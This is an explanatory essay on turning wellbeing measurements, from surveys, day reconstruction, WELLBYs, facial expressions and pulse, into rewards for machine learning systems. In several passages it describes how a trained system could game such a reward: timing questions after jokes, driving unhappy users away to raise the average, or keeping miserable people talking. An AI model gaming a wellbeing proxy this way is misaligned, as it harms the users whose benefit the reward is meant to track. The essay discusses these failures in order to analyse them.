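# Measuring wellbeing as a reward signal for learning systems

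## What it takes to turn wellbeing into a reward

Wellbeing is how well a moment or a life goes for the person living it. Psychologists, economists and governments have measured it for decades, mostly to describe populations or judge policies. Engineers can also use these measurements to train machine learning systems. They train many systems by giving each action a number, called a reward, and adjusting the system so that its rewards tend to increase. If such a system is supposed to benefit people, its reward has to be based on some measure of benefit, because training adjusts the system only according to its reward.

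Turning wellbeing into a reward is harder than describing the wellbeing of a population. A survey researcher can publish a rough measure with its caveats, and a sensible reader will take them into account. But a system trained on that measure learns to do more of whatever raises the number, even if the number rose because a question was badly worded or software misclassified a grimace as a grin. It is therefore worth defining carefully what kind of number a reward is, and what "benefit" means, before connecting the two.

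### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards. At each step, the system is in some state, which is the information it has for choosing an action. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far, and an action might be sending a reply. The chatbot then receives a reward, and the person's response puts it in a new state. The rule that links states to actions is the system's policy, and training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

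Training usually aims at more than the next reward. It raises a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more than earlier ones. Suppose an app plans the evenings of Ana, an amateur rower, and gets one reward an hour for how she feels. A hard training session scores −2 for the hour it lasts and +1 for each of the four hours afterwards, when she is tired and pleased with herself. An evening on the sofa scores 0 throughout. With γ at 0.9, the session totals about +1.10, so the app prefers it to the sofa. With γ at 0.5, it totals about −1.06, so the app prefers the sofa. Ana's feelings are the same in both calculations, so someone has to choose γ on grounds other than measurements of Ana.

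The rewards in that example came from nowhere. In practice nobody can sit beside a chatbot and score millions of replies, so engineers often train a second system, a reward model, to predict what people would have judged. People look at two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each output a number, r(A) and r(B), and the usual assumption is that the chance of a person picking A depends only on the gap between them:

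P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have the same score, the reward model predicts that people will pick A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score outputs nobody has looked at, and its scores serve as the rewards in the loop.

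The gap in this reward between two outputs reflects how consistently people prefer one of them, not how much better it makes anyone's life. If 95% of judges prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the formula gives a gap of about 2.9. If 60% prefer a reply that encourages someone to ring an estranged brother, the gap is about 0.4. The policy therefore gains about seven times as much reward from correcting the spelling as from encouraging the call.

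Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make a related complaint about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They point out that researchers justify fitting these models to human preferences by saying it benefits users, but most of the work maximises a single reward number without accounting for who benefits and by how much.

### What the number is supposed to measure

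Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well for someone. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

The choice of theory matters to an engineer because each theory requires different measurements, as Ana's training session shows. A hedonist needs to know how she feels during the intervals and for as long afterwards as the session affects her feelings. A desire theorist needs to know whether she wanted to go, and perhaps whether she would still have wanted to had she known about the sleet. An objective-list theorist might ask for her times over 2,000 metres, or whether she and her doubles partner are becoming friends. These measures can differ in sign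 as well as size. Suppose the river floods and Ana, after a minute's annoyance, spends the hour in a hot bath. She feels better than she would have on the water, but her desire to train is unsatisfied and her rowing has not improved.

A hedonist can still judge the session good by counting the pleasure Ana feels afterwards. *Happiness*, a textbook section on AI systems that promote it, lists how a wellbeing function should weigh the short-run pain of studying or exercising against later happiness as an unsolved design question. But if Ana is never satisfied and feels no pleasure afterwards, the hedonist has to call the session a mistake, while the other two need not.

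In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin proposes a way to proceed without first settling the theory of wellbeing. If a system is to promote some measure derived from what a person values, then a life that scores highly on that measure should be good for the person. One can test a candidate measure by imagining such a life and checking which of the usual goods it lacks. Butlin adds a second test based on Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine" that gives its user any experiences she likes while nothing real happens to her. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be a good one, so a measure that gives it top marks, as a pure pleasure score does, deserves suspicion.

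One way to avoid the philosophy might be to measure the reward that the human brain itself learns from. Butlin sees some merit in this. Food and company are rewarding to people, progress in learning may be too, and a life full of these would include much of what is on the list. But there may be no such reward to measure. The brain seems to use several learning systems, which may not share one reward function, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice. A life of direct brain stimulation might also count as high-reward, which raises the experience machine problem again.

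Economists distinguish experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts, from decision utility, which is the value attributed to an option because a person chooses it. This distinction applies across these theories and comes up constantly in the data. Ana sets an alarm and pays club fees, so the session has high decision utility, even though its experienced utility is very low at the seventh interval. A system trained on her bookings will therefore learn something different from a system trained on her facial expressions.

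The gap is often less benign than Ana's. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know that they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five anyway, so anyone inferring preferences from the pointing would conclude that small children like fewer treats. The paper also draws on research that separates "wanting" from "liking" in the brain. An intervention can suppress one without affecting the other, so a person can crave something she no longer enjoys. Sotala suggests, as a conjecture, that liking is the better guide to what matters to people. This fits the addict but fits Ana rather badly, at least during the session.

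### Three attempts at the sum

The idea of calculating wellbeing is much older than computers. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, gave a procedure in 1789, in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The value of a pleasure or pain depends on seven things:

- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty
- its propinquity, meaning how soon it comes
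- its fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- its purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- its extent, the number of people it reaches

Bentham proposed judging an act by adding up the pleasures it produces for one affected person, at first and later on, and subtracting the pains. The same is then done for everyone else affected, and the balances are added together. He thought people should keep this method in mind and follow it as closely as they could, though he did not expect anyone to carry it out before every moral judgement.

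Most of the items on Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure valuable correspond to parts of the training loop. Intensity is the size of a reward, and duration is the number of steps over which it keeps arriving. Certainty matters because the system maximises expected reward, which weights each reward by its probability. Propinquity, or nearness in time, corresponds to the discount factor γ. Fecundity and purity concern what follows a pleasure, which the loop captures as later rewards in the sum. Extent, the number of people affected, has no counterpart in the loop, so other people count only if someone includes them in the reward.

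Bentham had no way of measuring intensity, and more or less admitted it. He said that when people value an estate in land, they consider how long they will hold it, how certain it is and how soon it comes to them, but never the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the British economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would record a person's level of pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The area under the curve between two times would be the person's happiness over that period. Edgeworth was at least partly serious. According to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, he held that utility was directly measurable and looked to the new "physio-psychology" for a way to measure it.

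*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program written in 2005 and named after Bentham, which calculates the net pleasure expected from each action its user is considering. The full calculation multiplies intensity, duration and probability for each person affected and adds the products, but Jeremy leaves out duration. For each person and each action, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, worth 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and one of three likelihoods, worth 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two, adds the results for everyone affected, and recommends the action with the highest total.

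Here is Ana's evening done that way, with Ben, her doubles partner, as the other person affected.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | very displeasurable, very likely: −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | somewhat pleasurable, somewhat likely: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Cancel | neither: 0 | somewhat displeasurable, somewhat likely: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

Jeremy recommends cancelling. If we restore duration, in hours, and follow Bentham in counting what comes afterwards, Ana's session still contributes −2 × 1 × 0.8 = −1.6, but the four hours of mild satisfaction that follow add 1 × 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. With Ben's hour unchanged at 0.5, training totals 2.1 against −0.5 for cancelling, so Jeremy now recommends training, although the arithmetic was correct both times.

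### What kind of number this has to be

Jeremy's verdict also depends on scoring the five answers 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and nobody measured those values. They preserve the order of the answers, but so would many other numbers. If "very displeasurable" were worth −1.2 instead of −2, it would still be the worst answer, but Ana's entry in the simplified sum would become −0.96. Training would then total −0.46 and beat cancelling, at −0.5.

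On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal gaps represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, but zero is set by convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. On a ratio scale, equal gaps also represent equal amounts, and zero is not arbitrary. Duration has a zero like this, and a wellbeing score would too if zero meant a moment neither good nor bad for the person and negative scores meant bad moments.

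Adding or averaging scores makes no sense on an ordinal scale, which gives only their order, and much of what people report about their feelings comes as ordered answers. The placement of the zero causes problems less often, but they are worse. Suppose a companion chatbot gets a wellbeing score from 1 to 10 for every minute of conversation. Leaving discounting aside, ten minutes with someone at a miserable 3 add up to 30, while two minutes with someone at a cheerful 9 add up to 18, so training favours keeping unhappy people talking. If the zero is instead at the midpoint of 5.5, the same conversations total −25 and +7. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, because adding ten to every score leaves its predicted choices unchanged. This is harmless with one reward per reply, but not when rewards accumulate over conversations of different lengths.

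Psychologists assess measures on any scale for reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable if it gives about the same number when the thing it measures has not changed, for instance when the same person in the same mood answers twice, or when two observers rate the same video. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is said to measure, such as wellbeing. A reliable measure can still lack validity, as a bathroom scale would if it were used to measure wellbeing. Because nobody can observe wellbeing directly and compare it with the score, evidence for validity is indirect. Researchers check whether the score moves with other measures of wellbeing, drops after events that plainly hurt people, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the questions.

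For training, validity matters more than reliability. Random errors in a reward tend to cancel over thousands of examples, so an unreliable measure mostly means that training needs more data. They stop cancelling if they end up inside a reward model, which repeats the same mistake every time it scores the same output. Errors of validity point in a consistent direction, and training pushes the system in that direction. Any measure used in place of wellbeing is a proxy. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy up so far that wellbeing stops rising with it, or falls.

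### Whether the loop is already utilitarian

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that designing the reward carefully comes too late, because reinforcement learning already has a moral theory built in, "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". Act utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever available one produces the most total good, counting everyone equally, and hedonists among them take the good to be pleasure. Roff argues that the utilitarian and the learning system both judge an action by the future good it leads to. Both also need a signal of the good that is not itself a moral notion, pleasure for the utilitarian and reward for the system, and both are told to maximise it. She concludes that the old objections to utilitarianism will return as engineering problems. For example, a system that finds an unintended way to collect reward is doing what anyone told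 to maximise pleasure would do.

The likeness is real, but adding up rewards does not settle what is being rewarded. The same loop can train a system whose reward is for winning at chess, keeping promises, Ana's wellbeing alone, or the wellbeing of whoever is worst off. Only some of these rewards have to do with pleasure, and none is a total over everyone. The loop lacks Bentham's "extent", and maximising without it is not utilitarianism. Roff's example of act utilitarian reasoning is someone who jumps a queue because it will bring her more pleasure, but an act utilitarian would also have to count the annoyance of the people behind her. The queue-jumper is an egoist, and a system that maximises its own reward is closer to her than to Bentham. Roff also grants that "the design of the reward is a normative choice", which seems to concede most of the point.

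A weaker version of Roff's claim still holds, and it is the one worth worrying about. When everything that matters goes into one number and the system maximises a sum, anything can be traded for enough of anything else. Anderson and colleagues gave up on the theory behind their program Jeremy for this reason. They noted that most ethicists object that the theory could permit killing one person to save five. A later program of theirs, MedEthEx, advised on whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It scored each option separately on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, and learned which option should win from cases on which ethicists agreed. Anderson and colleagues reported that adding up the duties with fixed weights could not express how the duties related to one another. Roff similarly suggests constraining what the system may do, or giving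 it some notion of having had enough reward.

Treating people equally is also a value choice. Rosenfeld and Xu define social welfare, a single figure for how well many people are doing, as an average of individual utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. Setting every weight to 1 is the utilitarian choice. They argue that anyone who trains a system on a plain average has made that choice, even if they only meant to maximise accuracy. In a deployed product, a plain average may not even weight people equally. If it is taken over conversations, a person who has fifty conversations a day counts fifty times as much as a person who has one.

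An engineer who wants to reward a system for benefiting people has to make a series of decisions, which the loop does not specify. She needs a signal from each person, such as an answer to a question, a facial expression, a choice or a rating. She has to turn that signal into a score for an event, such as Ana's hour on the river. Then she has to combine the scores of many events into a total for each person over time, and the totals of many people, including Ben, into one figure. Training begins only after these steps, and it starts to change the behaviour that the signal came from, and sometimes the people too.

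## Asking people how they feel

The most direct way to find out how someone is doing is to ask, and researchers call the answer a self-report. Researchers judge most other signals of wellbeing, including smiles and social media posts, partly by how well these signals agree with self-reports, so any systematic error in self-reports carries over to the other signals.

### Asking about moments

In experience sampling, a person's phone buzzes at irregular times and she records how she feels right then, and often what she is doing. Earlier studies asked for four to nine ratings a day over several days, according to *The Role of Affect Spin*. The average of the ratings is her score for the period. The ratings depend little on memory, and each belongs to a particular moment, which is useful for a reward. But Ana can't answer while she is rowing an interval. If she misses that buzz and is back in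 the boathouse for the next one, the study has no rating from the worst part of her evening.

*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the day reconstruction method, which collects similar data in one sitting. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) used it with 229 employed women in Texas. On a Thursday evening, the women answered general questions about their lives, then divided Wednesday into episodes, such as breakfast or the drive to work, and noted when each began and ended. They then described each episode and rated how strongly they had felt various emotions during it. They listed about 14 episodes each, and the questionnaire took 45 to 75 minutes.

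Krueger and Schkade turned the ratings into a score called net affect ("affect" is psychologists' term for feelings). For each episode, they subtracted the average of three negative feelings from the average of three positive ones, then averaged the results, weighting each episode by its length. Suppose Ana rates her feelings from 0 to 6. Her positive and negative feelings average 1 and 3 during an hour of training, 4 and 0 over two hours of supper with Ben, and 2 and 1 on the one-hour journey home. Her net affect for the evening is (−2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.75. Another score, the U-index, is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. If Ana's strongest feeling was negative only during training, her U-index is 25%. The U-index depends only on which feeling she rated highest in each episode, so it avoids adding up ratings that may show only which feelings were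 stronger, not by how much.

The original study covered 909 employed women. *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters*, a textbook chapter, gives their average scores as 4.7 for sex, 4.0 for socialising, 3.6 for watching television, 3.0 for both childcare and housework, and 2.6 for commuting. A system that planned parents' days from these scores alone would replace much of their childcare with television.

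It is less clear that reconstructing a day recovers what people felt at the time. Kahneman and colleagues found that their results corresponded closely to established findings from experience sampling. Dockray and colleagues compared the two methods in 94 working women, and *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* reports their correlations between the methods as 0.58 to 0.90, after correction for measurement error. Those correlations show how well the methods agreed on which women felt better overall. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method* compared reports of the same moments and found that agreement varied considerably with the kind of analysis. A system that learns from individual episodes needs the methods to agree about those episodes, so the high correlations between people are only partly reassuring.

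### Asking about a whole life

Life satisfaction questions are about people's lives as a whole, not how they feel at particular moments. The British version is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10. For the Cantril ladder, which the Gallup World Poll uses in nearly every country, people imagine a ladder whose top step, 10, is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step, 0, is the worst. Their score is the step they say they are on.

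On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, people rate five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Suppose Ana gives the first four statements 6, 5, 6 and 6, and gives 3 to the last, which says that she would change almost nothing if she could live her life over. Her average is 5.2.

These questions are quick to answer. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) surveyed a panel of American adults online. A single life satisfaction question took them about 12 seconds, and the five statements took well over a minute. *The measurement of wellbeing* (Plant, 2019) recommends measuring life satisfaction, largely for practical reasons. Plant would prefer to measure happiness directly, but a day reconstruction takes about 40 minutes, and far more data exist on life satisfaction.

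A third approach produces a profile instead of a single score. The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA model divides wellbeing into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The usual questionnaire, the PERMA-Profiler, has three questions on each element, answered from 0 to 10, and the element's score is the average of the three answers. This suits an objective list theorist, who can see that Ana scores 8 for accomplishment and 4 for relationships. But a reward has to be one number, so someone must decide how much accomplishment makes up for poor relationships. A plain average gives every element equal weight. With a life satisfaction question, people weight the parts of their lives themselves, which *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters* counts as a democratic advantage.

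The choice of question matters because different questions can measure different aspects of wellbeing. Kapteyn and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The life satisfaction questions formed one group, while questions about positive and negative feelings the day before formed at least two more. Feeling less stressed and feeling more joyful are therefore different changes, but net affect doesn't distinguish them because it subtracts negative feelings from positive ones. People with higher incomes also reported clearly higher life satisfaction, but income had no consistent relation to their feelings the day before. A financial assistant might therefore look more useful if its reward were based on life satisfaction rather than daily mood.

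### How consistent the answers are

Researchers measure reliability by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the answers. Kapteyn and colleagues did this with 3,938 people, on average 27 days apart, and Krueger and Schkade did it with 229 women, two weeks apart.

| Measure | Study | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Kapteyn and colleagues | 0.79 |
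| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Kapteyn and colleagues | 0.74 |
| Ladder, present life | Kapteyn and colleagues | 0.71 |
| Happy yesterday | Kapteyn and colleagues | 0.57 |
| Anxious yesterday | Kapteyn and colleagues | 0.45 |
| Life satisfaction, four possible answers | Krueger and Schkade | 0.59 |
| Net affect from day reconstruction | Krueger and Schkade | 0.64 |

For comparison, household income correlated at 0.96 among the same Texan women. The low correlations for "yesterday" partly reflect real change, since people have better and worse days. Real change is a less convincing explanation for low correlations in life satisfaction. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study that asked about life satisfaction at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, and the answers correlated at only 0.62. Both answers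 matched what the same people had said in earlier years about equally well, so the interview had apparently not changed anyone's view of their life, and the disagreement was mostly random error.

If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, a correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people and 40% is noise. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 2, meaning that they typically lie about 2 points from the average. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so someone whose usual answer is 7 will often say 6 or 8 by chance. These errors mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of people, but they are a serious problem for a system that has to learn what is good for Ana in particular.

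### What the answers agree with

Consistent answers could still measure something other than wellbeing. One check is to ask people who know the respondent. Lucas cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which self-reports and reports by others correlated at 0.42 on average. That is well above chance, but the two kinds of report don't share most of their variation, and friends don't know everything about how the respondent feels.

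Another check is to compare people's reports with their brain activity. *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters* describes an experiment in which researchers put an equally hot pad on each participant's leg. People who reported more pain showed more activity in the relevant part of the brain. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) object to relying on this kind of evidence, because a researcher who says that happiness shows up in a certain part of the brain has already assumed that the reported happiness was real.

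Kaiser and Oswald tested whether people's reported satisfaction predicts what they do next. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people for decades in Germany, Britain and Australia. The surveys recorded how satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health, and whether in the following year they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction rating predicted the event better than a set of facts about income, education, employment and family combined. The less satisfied people were, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was roughly linear.

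Satisfaction often explained only slightly more of the variation than social and economic facts did. For moving house in Germany, the figures were 9.1% and 8.9%. Leaving a job or a partner is a choice, so the result is stronger evidence that the answers reflect decision utility than that they reflect experienced utility. For example, someone may report low job satisfaction because she has already decided to leave. The study also tested satisfaction with parts of life, not with life as a whole.

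Plant cites a Finnish study in which low life satisfaction scores predicted suicide 20 years later, even after the researchers controlled for other risk factors. Scores also fall when people lose their jobs or their spouses. These patterns would be hard to explain if people's answers were arbitrary, but they don't show that the answers are precise enough to distinguish a slightly helpful chatbot from a slightly annoying one.

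### What distorts them

Some distortions come from the questionnaire. Kapteyn and colleagues asked people how happy they had felt yesterday shortly after asking how satisfied they were with life. The answers about yesterday were more like ratings of life as a whole, and the researchers suspect the question order was responsible. The answer options matter too. When people could answer only yes or no to whether they had been happy yesterday, their answers a few weeks apart correlated at 0.36, compared with about 0.5 when they had five or seven options.

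The effect of mood is more disputed. Krueger and Schkade mention earlier research in which finding a dime just before a questionnaire, or the weather that day, influenced people's reported life satisfaction. Kapteyn and colleagues cite a large later study that found no effect of weather. Replication Index, a research blog, rejects the claim that such measures are extremely sensitive to context, because scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale have correlated above 0.8 over a month. In a study of 249 students who answered three times, the immediate situation accounted for an estimated 4% to 25% of the variation, depending on the measure.

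For a national survey, 4% is reassuring, because people's good and bad moments largely cancel out. But on a scale with a standard deviation of 2, it still means typical swings of 0.4 points. A system that decides when to ask could exploit those swings to increase its reward. It could ask right after a joke, or on a Saturday, since people asked at weekends report having been happier the day before. Asking at random times that the system can't influence prevents the easiest form of this manipulation.

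People may also give the answer that makes them look good or spares someone's feelings, which psychologists call social desirability. Lucas lists unwillingness to answer honestly as one way self-reports can fail. Retesting won't reveal the problem, because someone who adds a point out of politeness every time will give consistent answers. The risk is greater when a friendly chatbot asks whether it has helped.

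Some people never answer. Kapteyn and colleagues got answers from 79% of the panel members they invited, and from 93% of those when they asked again. The 2010 American Time Use Survey, which asked people about their feelings during three activities of the previous day, had a response rate of 57%, according to *Child Care Time, Parents’ Well-Being, and Gender*. Missing answers do more harm in training than in a survey, because the system can affect who is missing. Suppose an app has ten users, five who would answer 8 and five who would answer 4, for an average of 6. If the app annoys three of the unhappy users into deleting it, the average among the remaining users rises to about 6.9, even though nobody feels better. An engineer can prevent this by following up with everyone who started, including people who left.

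### The wellbeing-adjusted life year

A life satisfaction score describes a person at one time. Economists use the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, to compare benefits that last for different periods and reach different numbers of people. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It is a coarser version of Edgeworth's area under the curve that uses life satisfaction instead of pleasure and years instead of moments.

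Suppose Ana's rowing club runs a course for 30 beginners. For the first six months their life satisfaction is 0.4 points higher than that of similar people who applied and lost out in a draw for places. For the next six months it is 0.2 points higher, and then the difference disappears. The course has produced

30 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 9 WELLBYs.

If it cost £4,500, each WELLBY cost £500. The club could instead have paid for counselling that raised the life satisfaction of three depressed members by 2 points each for 18 months. That is also 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 WELLBYs, so the measure ranks the two equally.

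This calculation assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth the same as a step from 8 to 9, and that Ana's points are the same size as Ben's. Researchers dispute both assumptions. The position of zero doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only changes in score. It would matter if the project lengthened someone's life, because each extra year would then count for its full score above zero.

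Most of a chatbot's effects are very small when measured in WELLBYs. A reply that raised someone's life satisfaction by 0.1 points for a week would produce about 0.002 WELLBYs, so about 500 people would have to benefit that much to produce one. An effect of this size could still be worthwhile for a product with millions of users, if anyone could detect it.

### Using the answers as rewards

Detecting it takes a lot of people. Suppose an engineer randomly gives half of the users a new version of a chatbot and later asks everyone to rate their life satisfaction. The number of people she needs in each group is roughly

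n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the effect she hopes to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of noticing a real effect of that size. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.1, n is about 6,300, or 12,600 people in all. A standard deviation of 2 may even be optimistic. *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan* reports 2.34, which raises the figure to about 8,600 per group. Because δ enters as a square, an effect of 0.01 points would take 100 times as many people.

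She can reduce the number of people she needs by also asking everyone before the trial and adjusting for their first answers. If the two answers correlate at 0.74, as in Kapteyn and colleagues' panel, she needs only about 2,800 people per group. But each person answers twice, so she still needs about 11,200 answers across both groups. If the correlation is 0.59, as Krueger and Schkade found, she needs about 4,100 people per group and 16,400 answers, which is more answers than if she had asked each person once.

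A learning system can change its behaviour without waiting for statistical significance, but it faces the same noise and has to learn about thousands of choices instead of one. Answers are also infrequent. The German panel that Kaiser and Oswald used measures life satisfaction once a year, according to *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany*. An app that makes Ana three suggestions a day would make about 1,100 between answers. If her score rose by a point, the cause could be one of those suggestions or something unrelated, such as her sister moving back to town.

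The delay also causes problems in the training loop. With the discount factor of 0.9 per hour that made Ana's training worthwhile, a reward that arrives a week later counts for about one fifty-millionth of its value. The engineer can move the discount factor closer to 1, but then each action also gets credit for everything else that happens during the week.

Experience sampling has less of this problem, since a rating can arrive within an hour of the action. If the app chooses some of its suggestions at random, it can compare how people feel after each kind. But it constantly interrupts people, and the ratings capture little of the benefits that come later. Day reconstruction covers more of the day but takes far more effort. Krueger and Schkade paid each woman $50 for the first session and $100 for the second. At that rate, the first session alone would cost $630,000 for 12,600 people.

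Self-reports are easier to use for comparing whole versions of a system than for rewarding single actions. An engineer can randomly assign people to versions, survey them all about their wellbeing weeks or months later, and keep the version whose users report doing better. To train the system between surveys, she needs a signal that arrives within seconds and costs almost nothing to collect. She can use the survey answers to check whether that signal tracks wellbeing.

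## Reading wellbeing from faces, voices and bodies

Ana may grin or groan at her app's suggestion before she types a reply. A camera, a microphone or a watch that measures her pulse can record that reaction within a second, without any effort from her. These signals arrive fast enough to serve as rewards for single actions, but answers to questions rarely do.

Software then reduces the recording to features, such as how far the corners of the mouth have risen or how fast the head is nodding. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, turns the features into a valence score, an estimate of how pleasant or unpleasant the person's feeling is. One simple score is the probability of a pleasant feeling minus the probability of an unpleasant one. If the classifier gives Ana a 70% chance of feeling something pleasant, 10% something unpleasant and 20% neither, the app's reward is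 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Even a mediocre classifier can be useful. Suppose Ana likes 60% of the app's rowing suggestions and 50% of its film suggestions, and the classifier is right about her 70% of the time. It will classify her as pleased by 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the rowing suggestions and 50% of the film suggestions. Rowing still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, so the app needs about six times as many reactions to detect it. That is practical when reactions are easy to collect. More data won't help if the classifier's mistakes favor one kind of suggestion, for instance because Ana laughs at punning film titles whether or not she wants to see the films.

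The labels also matter because a classifier learns to detect whatever they record. They might record what observers thought a face showed, what the person said she felt, or what was happening at the time, such as a point scored in a game. If the reward is supposed to track wellbeing, the person's own report is the obvious label, but the best-documented systems mostly use other labels.

### Systems that learned from faces

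In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other common things. In a pilot with seven people, expressions of contentment correlated with ratings of the sketches at 0.58 and amusement at 0.55, while concentration, which looks like frowning, correlated at −0.58. They then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches and trained one network to predict the expressions a sketch would produce. Another network learned to adjust the drawings to produce better predicted expressions. The predictor served as a reward model, although the method wasn't reinforcement learning.

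In a blind comparison, 79 people preferred the adjusted drawings 2,843 times and the originals 1,770 times. Viewers' faces also showed more amusement and less sadness in response to the adjusted drawings, but their other expressions didn't change by a statistically significant amount. The adjusted cats tended to have larger, smiling faces.

People sometimes smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces on the webcam feed, rather than at the drawings. One user smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder as they saw more sketches, so a system that ignored this drift would overrate its early drawings.

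Jaques and colleagues describe an older tutoring system for children whose reward comes closer to plain valence. The reward combined the valence and engagement that software detected in the children's faces. The system was meant to keep the children engaged, which is not quite the same as making them happy or teaching them.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied reactions that people did not intend as feedback. They showed 17 people a game in which a taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay rose with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care about the outcome. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research. A network then learned to estimate which event had occurred from the participants'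 facial movements and head motion. It used data from just before and just after each event, because people often react late and sometimes react in anticipation.

Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces alongside a version of the game with the objects disguised, and ranked the three objects by value. Their score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, and only one did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests.

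The network beat chance on held-out recordings of the same 17 people. In live sessions with ten new people, the taxi changed its driving in response to their faces, and in nine sessions it earned more than a random policy would. A random policy is a weak baseline, but in seven sessions the taxi's final estimate of the rewards was also accurate enough for it to drive optimally. Cui and colleagues then adapted the network to a robot sorting rubbish. Averaged over viewers, the network's ranking of eight recordings agreed with the true ranking at τ = 0.70.

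A person's face can show how well a task is going when they earn money from it and have nothing else to look at. Cui and colleagues point out that people outside a laboratory are often busy with their own tasks. If Ana frowns near her phone, she may be reacting to the app, an email or the sun.

Voices have had less attention in this work. Jaques and colleagues imagine a home assistant that learns from a user's frustrated tone, and Cui and colleagues list vocalisations among the reactions a system could use, but both tested only faces. People's reactions during conversation are hard to read even with a camera. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a system that looks at users' faces for signs that a robot has misunderstood them. Its designers knew of no facial expression model that could process video and recognise complex states such as confusion, so they used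 models that track facial movements.

### Pulses and brain signals

A pulse is harder to fake than a smile. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the extremities, and each pulse in a fingertip becomes smaller. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, had four people drive around a simulated maze for about 20 minutes each with a sensor on one finger. A network learned to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view, so afterwards it could score any view without a person in the loop. A simulated car then learned to drive with the reward

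λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

where the task reward was, for example, the car's speed. With λ around 0.25, the car learned faster than it did from the task reward alone. It also did better than a car whose reward replaced the predicted pulse with a bonus for staying away from walls, so the network had learned something more than distance. With a low enough λ, however, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

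The pulse in this experiment indicates physical arousal, not how pleasant the experience feels. Ana's pulse races during interval training, on a first date and when she nearly hits a bridge. An app trained to keep her calm would, like the car, learn to favour inactivity.

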